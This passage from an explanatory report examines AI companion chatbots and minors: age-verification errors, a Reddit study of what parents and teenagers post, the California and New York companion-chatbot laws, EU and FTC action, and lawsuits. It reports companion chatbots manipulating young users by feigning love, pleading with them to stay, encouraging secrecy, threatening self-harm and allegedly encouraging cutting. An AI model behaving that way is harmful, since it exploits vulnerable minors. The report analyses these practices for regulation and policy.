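The ban removes the courtship, the clinging farewells and the sexual scenes for minors the company recognises, but recognising them is difficult. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and its software correctly identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It flags 90 minors and 45 adults. The other ten minors keep full access, and the 45 adults, a third of everyone flagged, may have to show an identity document or scan their face to get back in. A stricter setting would miss fewer minors but flag more adults. Identity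 documents can also leak, as Brigham and colleagues point out. When they tried Character.AI in December 2025, just after the ban took effect, verification by an outside company was optional, at least for a user who gave an adult's date of birth.

No one seems to have tracked where the teenagers excluded from Character.AI went, so it's unclear whether the ban reduced the number of minors who use companions or mostly moved them to other apps. The developer of HereHaven was openly trying to attract people leaving Character.AI, and with hundreds of companion apps in the stores, a determined 15-year-old could find a replacement in minutes. Some of these apps have weaker safeguards than Character.AI had. Some teenagers may have stopped using companions or moved to ChatGPT.

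Some teenagers would also lose support that matters to them. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) collected Reddit posts in which one user said they had no family to confide in, only ChatGPT, and another said regular chats had improved their depression a lot. A third asked during an outage how they were supposed to hold back thoughts of suicide. The paper warns against treating its findings as an argument for outright restriction, because some adolescents have no other source of support.

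The third post could equally support a ban, since it is dangerous for a suicidal teenager to depend on a service that can fail at any moment. The better objection is that a companion that disappears overnight might leave an attached user with a loss like Tiam's when his scammer vanished with his money. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that platforms should give users technical and emotional support in leaving. Other researchers they cite propose advance notice, help with the transition and a copy of the chat history. Four weeks' notice is better than none, but it is short for someone who has talked to a character every night for a year.

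### What parents notice and what they miss

Strict supervision made a boy on Telegram more attractive to Lili, but the Iranian interviews can't establish that strictness makes teenagers easier to scam. They are stronger evidence that fear of parents keeps teenagers silent after something goes wrong. If software sends a girl's chats to her father, she may give up her AI companion or find one he doesn't know about.

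Berkane and colleagues compared what parents and teenagers write about the subject. They collected 1,489 posts from two Reddit forums for teenagers and 139 from six parenting forums, written between January 2023 and July 2026. They checked a language model's judgements against their own on a sample, then used the model to sort the posts by topic.

| What the post discusses | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
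|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what parents can see. Hours of chatting at night are noticeable, and a sexual message stands out when a parent reads the log. A conversation about a quarrel with a friend looks ordinary, so parents tend to miss it. If this is right, parents are badly placed to spot the stage of a companion relationship that most resembles grooming, when a teenager is confiding in the companion and nothing looks wrong.

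The explanation is plausible, but there are others. Parents usually post after discovering something alarming, and an explicit chat is more alarming than a friendly one. Many of their children were also much younger than the teenagers who posted. The percentages cover only what people chose to write about, so they don't measure how common each use is. However, Robb and Mann's survey also found emotional support somewhat more common than romance.

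Parents most often responded by restricting access (39% of their posts), followed by supervision (37%), which mostly meant reading chat logs. About a third described talking to the child about rules or risks. One parent who checked the logs knew that their daughter was deleting chats. Another judged sexual messages to an AI less worrying than sexual messages to a person, which is a reasonable view of sextortion risk in particular.

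Parents and experts also disagree about when a parent should hear about a chat. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 American parents and experts in developmental psychology about excerpts from real Character.AI chats donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirting as high risk, while experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. Parents wanted alerts about a wide range of topics, including sex, drugs and bullying. Experts preferred to involve parents only in a crisis and to give the young user other safeguards, such as prompts to reflect.

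The experts' approach suits attachment better, since no single affectionate message shows that a teenager is becoming dependent. The parents' approach suits threats, such as a character telling a 14-year-old that it will kill itself unless she stays, because one message is enough to identify them. Yu and colleagues also cite research showing that excessive surveillance damages trust and hinders teenagers' growing independence. In one study of parental control apps, 76% of children's reviews gave one star, though children who don't mind an app have little reason to review it.

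A reasonable compromise would be to tell parents how long and how late a child chats without showing them what the child wrote. Character.AI's weekly statistics could do part of this. Such a report would have revealed a habit like Nina's late nights while keeping her confidences private, but it would not have shown what was happening to R. The case for letting a parent read the chats is stronger for children as young as she was.

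### The laws of California and New York

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, October 2025), requires deployers to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Deployers must also tell minors that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit material, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). But these extra duties apply only to a user "that the operator knows is a minor" (LegiScan, *Bill Text*), so a developer who collects no data on age has little to do to comply with them. New York's earlier law avoids this problem by requiring chatbots to remind all users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human (WSHU, 2025).

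Both states passed much broader laws in 2026. On 10 September, Newsom signed California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026). The new safeguards are not yet in force. New York's start on 1 January 2027, and most of California's start on 1 July.

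California's *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) and New York's *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) cover many of the scammers' methods. *SB 1119* requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behaviour towards minors, while *S. 9051--B* bans it outright.

| Scammer's method | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring love | Covers expressing or simulating romantic interest | Covers implying a personal relationship |
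| Pretending to be someone | Covers claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | Covers suggestions that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions |
| Pleading with the victim to stay | Covers discouraging breaks or suggesting frequent returns | Covers emotional appeals |
| Encouraging secrecy | Covers advice to hide use or get around parental controls | Covers encouraging secrecy or isolation |
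| Asking for money | Covers purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship | No specific rule |
| Using earlier confidences | Memory off unless a parent changes it, with some exceptions from age 16 | Covers personal matters from an earlier session or more than 12 hours before |

Neither law lists threats as a separate category. New York's ban on emotional appeals would probably cover a character that threatens to leave. In California, a lawyer might have to argue that the threat discouraged the user from taking a break or amounted to a claim that the character feels an emotion.

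California also requires companies to turn off notifications by default and limit minors to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The daily limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a teenager with three companies' apps could chat for six hours a day. For minors, the law also fills the gap in advertising rules that Figueroa described. Companies must label adverts and may not use personal information from the chat to target them, though they may still advertise things the child has expressed an interest in during the session.

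The rules on money are narrow. They cover a character who says that the relationship will end unless the user pays, but probably not a message limit that happens to run out during a quarrel. The ban on dark patterns applies only to the design of the required safety features and controls, so it doesn't cover a misleading subscription screen. A family can sue over financial harm only if the harm exceeds $1,000 per child, and even a year on Seewa's more expensive plan would cost Ellie far less. A public prosecutor could still seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

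Independent audits are the main way to find out whether the controls work, but the first is not due until 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption would cover every company that sells only companions, judging by Appfigures' estimate of revenue for all companion apps together, so the audits would at first apply mainly to large companies such as OpenAI and Meta. The final law omits an earlier draft's requirement that the state's attorney general report publicly on the audits each year, as well as its provision allowing families to seek punitive damages (legislative record published by CalMatters, 2026).

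California's protections for minors may also have a gap in the first half of 2027. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so it would normally take effect on 1 January. The replacement safeguards begin only in July. If this reading is right, companies will have no specific duty for six months to remind Californian minors to take breaks or to keep sexually explicit material from them. The suicide procedure and the general rule against misleading people into thinking a chatbot is human will remain.

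Under the final text of the law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents, which leaves out the second option. The company should not notify the parent if this risks serious harm to the child, an exception that would matter to a girl like Hiva, who was afraid of her own family. But the law doesn't repeat this exception in a later rule, under which a company that knows a child has seriously self-harmed because of the chats must notify a parent if practicable.

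New York's law goes further. It covers almost any chatbot that gives continuing, adaptive answers, so it includes the general assistants that far more minors confide in. A company can't avoid the law by not knowing users' ages, because it must use a proper age check before offering anyone the features banned for minors. It can take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

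The law may also ban too much. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from playing Sherlock Holmes for a 16-year-old, because Holmes is a human character. A chatbot could break the rule on personal matters by asking a teenager how the previous day's exam went. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, called it the strongest such law in the country, and both descriptions may be accurate. A cautious company might respond by barring minors, which would protect them from manipulation but also take support away from teenagers who want it.

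### European law and federal action

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age with the aim or effect of materially distorting their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025. Unlike the neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques, it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". A companion that learned through training to keep lonely 14-year-olds awake by pleading with them to stay could fall under it even if nobody planned this. But a regulator would have to show that the pleading changed what the children did and that the harm was significant. The short delays that De Freitas and colleagues measured in adults would not be enough.

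In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters and measure harm to children. The study doesn't accuse the companies of wrongdoing, but it can require them to hand over internal documents that researchers never see. The agency's cases against NGL and Sendit show that it can also act on fake messages sold to minors, though a companion openly labelled as AI would be a harder case.

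### Allegations in court

The public learns about particular failures mostly from lawsuits, in which each side presents its own version. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves. The company can answer that it has since barred minors from open-ended chat, but that wouldn't settle what happened before the ban. According to ABC News, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults in breach of consumer protection laws.

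The PolyBuzz suit is also against Google, and no court has yet tested the mother's claims. In the posts Berkane and colleagues studied, PolyBuzz was the only companion app that parents named more often than teenagers did. It appeared in seven of the 62 parents' posts that named a product, typically after the parent had found messages on a child's phone. This fits the mother's account of a product that parents learn about late, but it isn't evidence for her specific allegations.

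A trial could reveal what a company knew, which settings it considered and what its logs contained. Several earlier cases will not go to trial because Character.AI and Google settled them, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.
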